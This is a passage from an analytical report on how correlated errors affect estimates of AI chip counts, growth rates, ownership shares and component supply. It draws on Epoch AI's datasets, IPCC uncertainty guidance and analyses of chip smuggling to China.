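where *C* is the probability that the first price is below its percentile *u* and the second below its percentile *v*, both written as fractions. Setting both to 0.05 gives 0.035, so the two prices are both in their lowest 5% in 3.5% of draws. A modeler can also turn this copula upside down by replacing every percentile with 100 minus itself, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The table compares the two with a Gaussian copula that has the same rank correlation, 0.68.

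| Copula | Both prices in lowest 5% | Both prices in highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Clayton, upside down | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Gaussian | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Independent prices | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Low prices mean more chips, so the Clayton copula makes a very large chip stock more likely than the other copulas do. The propagation formula gives the same result for the Clayton copula and its upside-down version, because with log-normal prices both also have the same correlation between the logarithms. The choice of copula usually affects the chance of an extreme result more than it affects a 90% interval.

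Chip modelers have too few price reports to estimate a copula from data, but they can consider how the errors arise. If several price ranges depend on one source that is usually about right but occasionally badly wrong, their errors would be nearly independent most of the time but move together in the worst cases. A modeler can simulate this without a copula formula, for instance by adding the same large error to all those prices in 5% of the draws.

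### Guidance for greenhouse gas inventories

Countries face similar problems when they estimate their greenhouse gas emissions. For each category of emissions, they typically multiply an activity, such as the amount of fuel burned, by an emission factor, then add up the categories. *Uncertainty analysis in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Ezcurra, 2025), training material for the UN climate secretariat, explains the two approaches to uncertainty offered by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Approach 1 is the propagation formula without covariance terms. It assumes uncorrelated inputs and roughly normal errors, with standard deviations of up to about 30%. Approach 2 is Monte Carlo simulation, which also suits larger, skewed or correlated errors. The GHG Management Institute notes that simulation can handle correlations over time as well as between categories.

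The IPCC expects countries to consider correlations before they choose a calculation method. Its guidance has them estimate parameter correlations along with the uncertainties, and only then combine the errors, according to *Uncertainties*, a chapter of a European guidebook on air pollution inventories (Kuenen, Dore and Pulles, 2019).

Ezcurra lists four ways to deal with dependence between inputs. An analyst can define the model so that its inputs are as independent as possible, split or merge categories to reduce the effect of dependence, model the dependence explicitly, or compare cases with no correlation, full positive correlation and full negative correlation. In a chip estimate, adding up four quarters of revenue before dividing by a shared price is similar to merging categories that use the same emission factor.

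In one of Ezcurra's examples, two factors in a product are correlated because one is calculated from the other. The analyst multiplies the mass of fuel by its energy content per tonne and by the emissions per unit of energy (the emission factor). The emission factor is a constant times the fuel's carbon content divided by the same energy content, so the energy content cancels. If the energy content is uncertain by 4% and the carbon content by 2%, together they contribute only 2% to the uncertainty of the emissions. Drawing the energy content and the emission factor independently would give 6%.

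Dependence between inputs is worth modeling only if it is strong and the result is sensitive to those inputs. In the Hopper model, for example, the hardware share of revenue may well have the same error in all four quarters, but allowing for this would raise the annual half-width only from 13.4% to 13.5%.

Approach 1 does allow for correlation between years when a country calculates the trend in its emissions. Its worksheet treats the error in an emission factor as the same in both years and the errors in activity data as independent. In Ezcurra's example inventory, the fuel data and the emission factors for carbon dioxide from energy industries are both uncertain by 5%, but the fuel data add 2.2 percentage points to the uncertainty of the national trend and the emission factors add only 0.5. An error in a chip price that persists from year to year would similarly add less to the uncertainty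 of a trend than independent yearly errors of the same size.

### Dependence in Epoch AI's models

Epoch AI keeps its models for Nvidia, AMD and Google chips in the ai-chip-counts repository. Epoch says a rewrite in January 2026 gave the three models similar formats and shared helper functions, but the models may still draw their random values separately. Epoch's written methodology sets Nvidia's price ranges by year but doesn't specify whether the code draws one price for each year or one for each quarter, so the interval for the 2024 Hopper total could be either of the two calculated above.

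It is unclear from the written descriptions which draws the models share across chip types and datasets, such as whether the code reuses the GB200's price draw for the GB300. If the code draws the GB300 price separately, it loses the strong correlation between the two prices. For the dataset on chip owners, Epoch AI applies uncertain ownership shares to its Nvidia sales model, but how it models uncertainty is explained mostly in the code.

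The descriptions of the simulations show some dependence between inputs. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI draws each chip version's share of a quarter's production, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A draw with more TPU v6e chips therefore tends to have fewer of the other versions, a negative correlation that is expected when the total is known.

In one case, the published ranges are enough to infer that the inputs were treated as independent. To check Amazon's own figure for Trainium2, Epoch estimates the number of these chips at two data centers that serve the AI company Anthropic. It puts 500,000 to 1 million in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 190,000 to 540,000 in Madison, Mississippi. Epoch then divides the sum by these sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips (70% to 85%) and by Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips (60% to 90%), which gives a total of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Independent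 log-normal draws for the four inputs give exactly this interval, whereas fully correlated errors in the two site estimates would widen it to 1.1 to 2.9 million. These errors are probably correlated to some degree because Epoch estimates both sites partly from satellite data, although Amazon's statements also narrow the range for New Carlisle.

Passing results from one dataset to another can also destroy the dependence between estimates. JCGM suggests that an analyst who needs an earlier result as an input can pick values at random from the saved draws. This works for a single quantity. But if the analyst picks H100 and B200 counts separately, a draw that assigned too much revenue to the H100 may be paired with one that assigned too much to the B200. To preserve the dependence, the analyst has to take both counts from the same run of the original simulation.

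### Publishing the draws

Epoch AI's data tables give a central value and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each entry. The table that accompanies *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 147,645 A100s for the first quarter of 2022, with an interval of 113,423 to 191,482. The same row gives 46,554 H100e, with an interval of 35,763 to 60,376. Each H100e figure is 0.315 times the corresponding number of chips, so the two columns have the same relative error. The table has no comparable information about how errors in different rows are related.

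The percentiles of individual entries add up to the percentiles of the total only if the errors are fully correlated. Otherwise, even the medians don't add up exactly when the distributions are skewed. For ten equal, independent log-normal entries, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the median of the total is almost 3% higher than the sum of the medians.

A modeler can solve this problem by publishing the joint draws, in a file with one row for each run of the simulation and one column for each entry. Three rows from the annual-price version might look like this, in thousands of chips:

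| Run | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 613 | 690 | 881 | 728 | 2,912 |
| 2 | 516 | 675 | 747 | 692 | 2,630 |
| 3 | 519 | 557 | 701 | 580 | 2,357 |

The price was $26,100 in run 1, $28,900 in run 2 and $31,400 in run 3. A reader who adds up each row and takes the percentiles of the sums will get the right annual interval without knowing the prices, or even that the quarters share a price. Readers can use the same file to calculate intervals for the second half of the year, growth between quarters or total computing power. If the datasets on owners and components used the same run numbers, readers could combine them with the sales data in the same way. For 200 entries and 10,000 runs, the file would contain 2 million numbers, which is small by current standards.

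Public code is a partial substitute, since anyone can rerun it and save the draws as long as that version and its input data remain available. A table of correlations would take less space than the draws and be enough for most sums, but it would not preserve skewed distributions or joint extremes. Even a sentence in the methodology saying which inputs the model draws once and which it draws separately would help readers. But joint draws reflect only the dependence included in the model. If two price ranges come from the same press report and the modeler draws them separately, the published file will show them as independent.

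## Where shared errors cancel in ratios, shares and residuals

Correlation between errors widened the interval for the 2024 Hopper total, but it usually narrows the interval for a comparison, because shared errors partly cancel. An analyst who assumes independent errors will then report too wide an interval, and may dismiss a difference that the data support. The parties to an agreement on AI chips would probably need comparisons as much as totals. They might ask how fast a stock is growing, how it compares with another country's, what share one owner holds, or how much supply remains after known uses.

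### Growth rates

The growth factor between two periods is the later count divided by the earlier one. If *u₁* and *u₂* are the relative standard deviations of the two counts, the propagation law gives

*u(growth)² = u₁² + u₂² − 2r u₁u₂*

An error that multiplies two sales estimates by the same factor cancels in their ratio. According to the table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales rose from 889,000 in 2023 to 2.67 million in 2024, a factor of 3.0. If the errors in Epoch's price ranges for the two years are independent, the 90% interval for the growth factor is about 2.5 to 3.7. If both prices are wrong by the same percentage, the interval is 2.8 to 3.3. The correct interval is probably between these two in width, because H100s were scarce in 2023, which may have made that year's price error different. If the assumed price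 was 10% too high in 2023 but correct in 2024, the growth factor would be 10% too high.

A constant percentage error also cancels in Epoch AI's estimate that quarterly sales of computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, because it moves every point on a logarithmic chart by the same distance and leaves the slope unchanged. A change in coverage does not cancel. Epoch has data on Nvidia and Google from 2022, but on Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. It expects little effect on the growth rate because it puts these three at less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its own table, however, they account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. If they had the same share in the previous two years, their addition to the data would raise the fitted growth rate by about 11%, and the true rate would be about 3.0-fold a year.

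The growth of a stock has a further source of correlation, because the later stock contains the earlier one. If *S₁* is the stock at the start of the year, *A* the chips added and *S₂* the stock at the end,

*u(S₂ ÷ S₁) = (A ÷ S₂) × u(A ÷ S₁)*

Suppose a stock *S₁* of 9 million H100e grows by *A* = 11 million in a year, and both figures have a half-width of 15%. An analyst who treats the two year-end stocks as independent would get a growth factor of 2.2 with a half-width of 18%. The formula gives a half-width of 12% if the errors in *S₁* and *A* are independent, and 5% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

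Estimates of growth can be much more precise than estimates of the level. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 159,000 H100e into China in 2024 (64,000 to 419,000) and 480,000 in 2025 (189,000 to 1.29 million). The largest uncertainty on the export side is the fraction of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors detect, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%. If this fraction was the same in both years, it cancels in the ratio between them. If the errors in the two years' estimates are independent, the growth factor ranges from 0.8 (a decline) to 12. If they have a correlation of 0.8, it ranges from 1.7 to 5.5. But it is doubtful that the fraction detected was constant, because some cases from 2025 may not have come to light yet.

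Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from the number of resellers in China and the volumes they trade. It splits 2025 into three periods that share a random error in this estimate, because independent draws had made the year's total look too certain. The shared error widens the uncertainty range of the total but cancels in comparisons between the periods.

### Ratios of two countries' stocks

The formula for growth also applies to the ratio of two countries' stocks, but how much of an error cancels depends on which chips each country has. Suppose a wrong price changes the count of one chip type by *e* percent, and this type makes up a fraction *w_A* of country A's computing power and *w_B* of country B's. The ratio then changes by about (*w_A* − *w_B*) × *e* percent. If both fractions are 50%, the price error cancels. If they are 70% and 20%, the ratio changes by about 0.5*e* percent.

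Relatively little error cancels in the ratio of China's stock to the rest of the world's. Most of China's legally imported Nvidia chips are models made for the Chinese market, and Epoch AI estimates the prices of the H20 and the H100 separately. Epoch's Huawei counts don't depend on Nvidia's prices. An error in the split of Nvidia's revenue widens the interval for the ratio because it moves the two stocks in opposite directions. Assigning $1 billion to the H20 instead of the H100 adds 12,000 H100e to China's stock and removes 35,000 from the rest of the world's.

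Smuggled chips have their own error sources, such as the detection rate and the number of resellers. In the methodology for its owners dataset, Epoch AI says that its figure for China covers only official purchases and domestic chips, and does not explicitly model smuggled chips. At the end of April 2026, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate as a separate category. This category appears in the dataset's graph only if the user switches it on, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners.

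Nvidia's worldwide sales already include the smuggled chips, so any chip added to China's stock must be subtracted from another owner's. Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from Nvidia's largest customers. The table below applies Epoch's low, median and high estimates of smuggling to an official Chinese stock of about 1.2 million H100e, the total implied by *Diversion and resale*, and a world stock of 20 million.

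| Smuggled chips (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Rest of world (million H100e) | Rest of world ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 18.80 | 15.7 |
| 0.29 | 1.49 | 18.51 | 12.4 |
| 0.66 | 1.86 | 18.14 | 9.8 |
| 1.60 | 2.80 | 17.20 | 6.1 |

Without smuggled chips, the ratio lies outside the range of the other three rows. If the official figures for China and the rest of the world had independent uncertainties of ±15% each, the ratio would be uncertain by about ±21%, much less than the factor of two between the low and high smuggling estimates.

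ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The low end of this interval is the sum of the low ends for legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented chips, and the high end is the sum of their high ends, as if all four errors were fully correlated. If the errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

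The errors for smuggled and rented chips may even be negatively correlated, because the same chip can't be both in China and in a data center abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of smuggling other chips, which the company denies. Counting a chip as rented instead of smuggled would leave ChinaTalk's total unchanged but lower the estimated number of chips inside China. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's computing power.

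### Ownership shares

An owner's share is the owner's stock divided by the total, which contains that same stock. If the owner has *x* chips and everyone else has *y*,

*u(share) = (1 − share) × u(x ÷ y)*

If an owner has 80% of the chips, its share is therefore well constrained even when the ratio is uncertain. With a half-width of 30% for the ratio, the share is uncertain by only 6% of its value. For an owner with 9%, roughly China's share in the table's median case, the share is uncertain by 27% of its value.

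Epoch mostly works in the other direction, multiplying a total by estimated shares to get each owner's chips. If the errors in the total and the shares are independent,

*u(owner's chips)² = u(total)² + u(share)²*

*covariance of two owners' relative errors = u(total)² + covariance of their relative share errors*

An error in the total raises or lowers all these owners' estimates together, while an error in the split raises some and lowers others, because a larger share for one owner leaves less for the rest.

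Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI adjusts analysts' estimates for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle to fit these statements. Its estimates for 2025 are about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

Suppose Nvidia's total is 10 million H100e with a half-width of 20%, and each company's share has a half-width of 15%. Microsoft then has 2.1 million H100e (1.58 to 2.63 million) and Meta has 1.3 million (0.98 to 1.63 million), so the intervals overlap slightly. Both estimates use the same total, so its error cancels in their ratio. If the five shares have a fixed sum and equally large errors, the correlation between any two share errors is -0.25. The ratio then has a half-width of 24%, and Meta has about a 0.05% chance of having more than Microsoft. Treating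 the two estimates as independent would give a half-width of 35% and a chance of 1.3%. Epoch AI warns users that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is implausible that their order is wrong.

When the five companies' stocks are added together, the errors in the split cancel but the error in the total remains, so the combined stock is uncertain by at least 20%. Treating the five intervals as independent would give only about 12%.

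Some errors cancel only in ratios between companies in the same group. The five companies probably pay 5% to 10% less per chip than smaller buyers, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3% to 6% relative to their share of revenue. An error in this correction changes the ratio of Microsoft's chips to a small cloud company's, but not the ratio of Microsoft's to Meta's. Epoch estimates the chips of xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave from data center capacity and company filings, mostly without using Nvidia's total. An error in that total therefore does not cancel in the ratio of Microsoft's chips to xAI's, and it changes the number of chips left for unlisted owners.

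### Residuals

A residual is what remains of a supply after an analyst subtracts known uses. Its variance is

*s(supply − use)² = s(supply)² + s(use)² − 2r s(supply)s(use)*

Errors that raise supply and use by the same amount cancel in the residual, which is supply minus use. Other errors can be large compared with the residual, because the residual is smaller than the supply.

Epoch's components dataset has an "Other" row for supply not assigned to Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. For HBM in the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI puts the row at 36% of supply, or about $2.65 billion of $7.5 billion. (Epoch AI's *FAQ* on components says about 38%.) That leaves $4.85 billion for the four designers. If supply and use each have a half-width of 15%, or $1.13 billion and $0.73 billion, the residual has these intervals:

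| Correlation | Half-width | Half-width as % of residual | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.34 billion | 50% | $1.3–4.0 billion |
| 0.8 | $0.70 billion | 26% | $2.0–3.3 billion |

The lower correlation is probably more accurate, because the estimates of HBM supply and use share few inputs, at least in the written methods. Epoch AI estimates supply mainly from memory makers' revenue and market shares, and calculates use from chip sales.

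Epoch AI considers the residual consistent with Chinese companies stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies that month. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, those stacks would be worth $1.3–1.7 billion, more than half of the residual. The rest of the residual would be 13% to 17% of supply, similar to the 15% that Epoch left unassigned in the following quarter.

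This is fairly good evidence of large Chinese purchases, but the 36% is weaker evidence of a rush at the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that the four designers used 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was roughly a third of supply in the earlier quarters too. It rose in dollars because the whole market grew. The later fall to 15% stands out more, but it depends on which quarter Epoch assigns HBM use to. If $500 million of the use assigned to early 2025 had taken place in late 2024, the residual would have fallen only from 29% to 22%. Epoch therefore trusts its annual residuals more than its quarterly ones.

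For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 87% of CoWoS capacity and 90% of HBM supply. It puts the probability that their use exceeded supply at about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM. With normal errors and half-widths of 15% for both supply and use, the probabilities would be:

| Correlation between supply and use | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% |
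| 0.8 | 1% | 4% |

A 5% probability for HBM therefore requires either strongly correlated errors or smaller ones. If the errors are independent, supply and use would both have to be known to within about 7%. That precision is plausible for CoWoS supply, since the year-end capacity figures behind it have ranges of about ±7%. The 5% may be too low if the model draws shared prices or revenue figures separately for each chip type and quarter, because annual use will then look too certain. But buyers cannot use more memory than was produced, apart from stocks built up earlier, and a modeler could discard draws that break this limit. The remaining errors in supply and use would then be positively correlated.

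Bookkeeping mistakes also end up in residuals. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category of owners. The mistake had added about 1 million H100e, which was 5% of the world total but perhaps a third of the Nvidia chips in that category.

Investigators also use residuals to look for smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares China's recorded server imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's much smaller recorded exports. In another case, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but an audit by Nvidia found only about 86,000, leaving 50,000 missing. Grunewald reports that Nvidia visited more warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it didn't say how many it found there. The missing chips account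 for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the list of alleged cases that Epoch AI used for its smuggling estimate, although its model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

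## What revenue, packaging and memory estimates have in common

The investment bank JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia's chips used 192,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. This agreement is stronger evidence that the figures are accurate if the two estimates rely on different information, because analysts who use the same information can make the same mistake.

### Shared provenance

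Two estimates have shared provenance if they derive from the same root source, which is the first document, measurement or statement behind a published figure. An analyst can test for this by asking whether correcting a hypothetical error in that source would change both estimates.

A source shared by two estimates may be open, inherited or hidden. It is open when both estimates cite it. For example, Epoch's H100 price ranges for 2024 and 2025 both cite Jensen Huang's statement about 4 million Hopper chips. It is inherited when an estimate relies on it indirectly, by using another estimate's result. It is hidden when two publications use the same newspaper report or informant without naming it, and even a careful reader of both may miss it.

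Figures can also move together or agree for other reasons. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that TSMC's capacity nearly doubled during 2025. Demand for AI chips drove both increases. This correlation is between the quantities themselves, and is no reason to think that an analyst who overestimates one will also overestimate the other.

A shared method can produce the same error from different data. Suppose two analysts have separate sources for TSMC's year-end capacity, but both assume that capacity grew steadily through the year. If TSMC installed most of its new machines in the autumn, both will overestimate capacity in the spring.

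Epoch AI calibrates some of its estimates, adjusting them to fit other figures. It builds its quarterly figures for the HBM market from company revenues and market shares, then checks them against the annual market totals stated by the memory maker Micron, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. The quarters add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion. Because Epoch made sure the totals matched, the match is little evidence that the market shares are right. Nvidia's disclosed Hopper total can no longer be used to test Epoch's count either, because Epoch raised its price assumptions partly to stay close to that total.

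### Inputs to the revenue route

Nvidia is the original source for its own revenue and for most of the split between chip types. Many reports give prices, but they draw on fewer sources. Epoch AI finds a relative consensus that an H100 cost in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025, but most of the evidence comes from one research firm, SemiAnalysis. Its figures include the range quoted in the *Financial Times*, an average price of $24,000 for 2024 and a price of $190,000 for a server with eight H100s in 2025. The other main piece of evidence is the $25,000 price implied by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

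Epoch also relies on SemiAnalysis for one of its two main price estimates for GB200 server racks (the bank HSBC supplied the other), for the timing of Trainium2 deliveries and for the number of Huawei 910C chips made in 2025. A mistake at SemiAnalysis could therefore affect the chip counts for several designers at once.

The revenue-based estimates also use some packaging and memory data. Epoch estimates that an H200 costs about $4,000 more than an H100 by multiplying the additional memory by $10–20 per gigabyte and adding Nvidia's usual margin. The parts costs behind Google's TPU prices include memory and packaging. Epoch estimates the packaging cost from TSMC's comments on its packaging revenue and from reports of who has booked its capacity.

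As a result, an error in the price of memory affects both the estimated number of TPUs and the estimated total cost of their memory, and can push the two in opposite directions. Suppose memory makes up half of a TPU's cost, and Epoch assumes a price per gigabyte that is 10% too high. The estimated TPU price is then 5% too high, and the estimated number of TPUs is about 5% too low. If Epoch uses the same price to convert gigabytes into dollars, the estimated total cost of the memory in those TPUs is about 5% too high.

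### Inputs to the packaging route

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch uses year-end figures from the trade press and draws a straight line between them:

| End of year | Wafers per month | Source named by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki, TrendForce |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | SemiWiki, DigiTimes |

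*CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post by Nenni on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, gives the same four ranges, so it is probably Epoch's source. The post reproduces text from a newsletter, SEMI VISION, which does not explain how it arrived at the ranges.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, may not be a separate source. Its *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) summarizes an article in the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*. It contains the same news about TSMC's plants as the SemiWiki post, including a permit issued on December 3 and a new building with room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. The capacity figures are similar but not identical. *Commercial Times*, citing institutional investors, gave 35,000 wafers a month for 2024, 70,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 for the end of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record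 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) takes its figure for 2025 from unnamed industry sources quoted by another newspaper, *Economic Daily News*.

Many of these forecasts may also derive from TSMC's own statements. TechSpot reported that TSMC told investors in October 2024 that its CoWoS capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025. The *Commercial Times* figures exactly double from 2024 to 2025, as do those of the market research firm IDC (2024), which expected an expansion from 330,000 wafers to 660,000. An analyst who knows one year's capacity can produce such a forecast from TSMC's statement alone.

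Relying on one source for both capacity figures can widen the uncertainty in annual supply. Interpolating between the midpoints of the capacity ranges for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. If the ranges are 90% intervals with independent errors, the interval for the total has a half-width of 5.2%. If the source made the same kind of mistake in both figures, the half-width is up to 7.0%. An earlier version of Epoch AI's component model sampled all uncertain parameters, including these capacity figures, independently.

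### Inputs to the memory route

SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, reports its total DRAM revenue and has said what share of it comes from HBM (40% in the last quarter of 2024, for example). Epoch divides the resulting HBM revenue by SK Hynix's share of the world market, as estimated by Counterpoint Research. It does the same with Micron's HBM revenue, then picks the more informative result for each quarter.

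The two calculations use separate company data but the same market share estimates. Counterpoint might, for example, put SK Hynix at 60% when its true share is 57%, and Micron at 17% when its true share is 20%. The world market estimate based on SK Hynix's data would then be 5% too low, and the one based on Micron's data 18% too high. A shared source can make estimates disagree in this way because market shares add up to 100%, so overstating one company's share means understating another's.

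The annual totals have better support. Micron's figure of $35 billion for 2025 is close to Goldman Sachs's estimate of $36 billion. But Goldman's analysts almost certainly knew about Micron's public statements, so the two figures may well be related.

### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) announced the components dataset. It may look like a second count of the chips, but the model works in the opposite direction:

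1. It takes the number of chips sold in each quarter from the AI Chip Sales data.
2. It moves them back in time to when TSMC and the memory makers produced the parts.
3. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold.
4. It converts chips into parts. For packaging, the formula is *CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)*, where the yield is the fraction of packages that work.
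5. It divides the result by an estimate of the world's supply.

One dataset takes the number of chips sold from the other, so any mistake in that number carries over to the number of parts. For example, an H100 price that is too high lowers the count of H100s and the count of CoWoS wafers for H100s by the same percentage. Agreement between the two datasets on the number of H100s is therefore no evidence that the number is right.

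The third step does add some new information. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory at the end of January 2026, and Epoch estimates the number of GPUs in it by dividing the GPU portion by the production cost per chip. Epoch tested this method on the H20. When the United States restricted exports of the chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. At Epoch's estimate of production cost, this amounts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in outside reports. This is a useful test of the cost estimate, although Epoch doesn't say where the outside reports got their number.

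Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the comparison with supply as a validation point for the sales model. This comparison is much more informative than one between the two datasets, because the estimates of supply and use share few inputs. If Epoch had counted far too many chips, the parts needed to make them would probably have exceeded the supply.

Epoch's estimate of logic wafer supply starts from the most solid data, TSMC's own quarterly revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes. Epoch divides this revenue by a price per wafer and then by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90%. In every quarter of 2025, Epoch counted between 4% and 13% more TSMC 3-nanometer wafers than SemiAnalysis did. Epoch suspects that its fixed price of $20,000 was too low at times. Logic supply is also a poor check on the number of AI chips, because the four designers that Epoch tracks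 used only about 10% of it.

### Root sources by estimate

The table below lists the main estimates in Epoch's sales and component data. An "input" enters the calculation directly. An "inherited" source enters through the chip sales estimates, and a "check" is an outside figure that Epoch compares with its own.

| Estimate | Nvidia filings and comments | TSMC node revenue | Memory makers' statements | Chip specifications | SemiAnalysis | TrendForce | SemiWiki | Investment banks |
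|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip sales | input | – | – | input | input | – | – | input |
| Google TPU sales | – | – | – | input | input | – | – | input |
| Trainium2 sales | – | – | – | – | input | – | – | check |
| Logic wafer supply | – | input | – | – | check | – | – | – |
| CoWoS supply | – | – | – | – | – | input | input | – |
| HBM supply | – | – | input | – | – | – | – | check |
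| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers | inherited, input | – | – | input | inherited | – | – | inherited, check |
| Google's share of CoWoS | – | – | – | input | inherited | input | input, check | inherited |
| Nvidia's share of HBM | inherited, input | – | input | input | inherited | check | – | inherited |

Several important sources have no column because each matters mostly for one row. These include Broadcom's comments for TPUs, Amazon's disclosure for Trainium2 and Counterpoint's market shares for HBM.

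SemiWiki provides both an input to Epoch's estimate of Google's CoWoS share and a figure to check it against. Epoch estimates the share at 13% for 2025, and the SemiWiki post also gives 13% for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Epoch divides by the capacity from SemiWiki but derives the numerator from TPU sales, so the shared source doesn't guarantee a match. For 2025, the post also gives AMD 8%, against Epoch's 8.6%, and Nvidia 63%, against Epoch's 59%. All of the post's shares are forecasts, apparently from December 2024.

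TrendForce's double role is a smaller problem than it appears, because its capacity figures come from its news service, which relays newspaper reports and operates separately from its research team. The HBM check also concerns a different quantity, the value of the memory each designer used. Counting source names can therefore overstate or understate how much the estimates share the same origins.

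### The argument from agreement

Epoch AI has "a fair amount of confidence" in its annual component estimates because they line up with several outside ones, which it calls independent. Its methodology introduces the comparisons with the principle that "[s]trong convergence across independently derived estimates increases confidence in the results." Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

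1. The estimates are independent.
2. Independent estimates with large errors rarely agree by chance.
3. So if the estimates agree, their errors are probably small.

A simple calculation confirms the second premise. The table shows how often two estimates differ by less than 3% if their errors are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of each estimate | Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a match within 3% |
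|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 4.2% | 52% |
| 15% | 0 | 21% | 11% |
| 15% | 0.9 | 6.7% | 35% |

If their errors are independent, two estimates are more than four times as likely to agree within 3% when the errors are small as when they are large. If the large errors have a correlation of 0.9, that ratio is only one and a half. The error the estimates share cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so agreement is evidence only that the independent parts of the errors are small.

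The number of comparisons matters too. With independent errors of 15%, the chance of at least one match within 3% is 11% for a single comparison but about 70% for ten separate ones. A reader should therefore look at all the comparisons, including those that failed. Epoch helps by publishing some large differences along with the matches:

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | Outside estimate | Difference |
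|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | +3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | -8% |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | -5% |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | -1% |
| Google or Broadcom, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) | +19% |
| Google or Broadcom, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | +37% |

Part of the gap for Google arises because JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's wafers, including those for other customers such as Meta. Epoch estimates that Google accounted for roughly 88% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2024 and 90% in 2025. If wafers are proportional to revenue, Epoch's figures imply about 58,000 and 90,000 wafers for all of Broadcom, and JP Morgan's figures are still 21% and 7% higher. Epoch says it can't explain the rest because the bank's method is not public.

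After this adjustment, the Epoch and JP Morgan estimates typically differ by about 10%. If their errors are independent and equally large, each has a standard deviation of about 7% (10% ÷ √2). This is a rough figure based on only five comparisons, and it excludes any error the two estimates share.

JP Morgan's and Epoch's estimates could well share some inputs. JP Morgan's analysts follow the same Nvidia earnings calls as Epoch, and they would probably notice if their wafer estimates implied the wrong revenue for Nvidia. Both also need to know how many packages fit on a wafer, which depends on the size of the chips. If Epoch counted 10% too many chips and also assumed 10% too many packages per wafer, it would get the right number of wafers, so the two wafer estimates could match even though Epoch's chip count was wrong.

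TrendForce's and Epoch's estimates of memory use agree closely for the largest user but less well for the others. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia accounted for 68% of the value of HBM used in 2025, and Epoch estimates 69%. For AMD, Google and Amazon, TrendForce has 10%, 9% and 8%, while Epoch has 7%, 8% and 6%. That leaves 5% for everyone else in TrendForce's estimates and 10% in Epoch's, a twofold difference that would matter to an analyst who wants to know how much memory went to Chinese chip designers.

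Other forecasts are further off. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use 535,000 wafers that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*. If these are logic wafers, as the article suggests, the forecast is almost twice Epoch's later estimate of about 283,000.

### Reasons to trust the agreement

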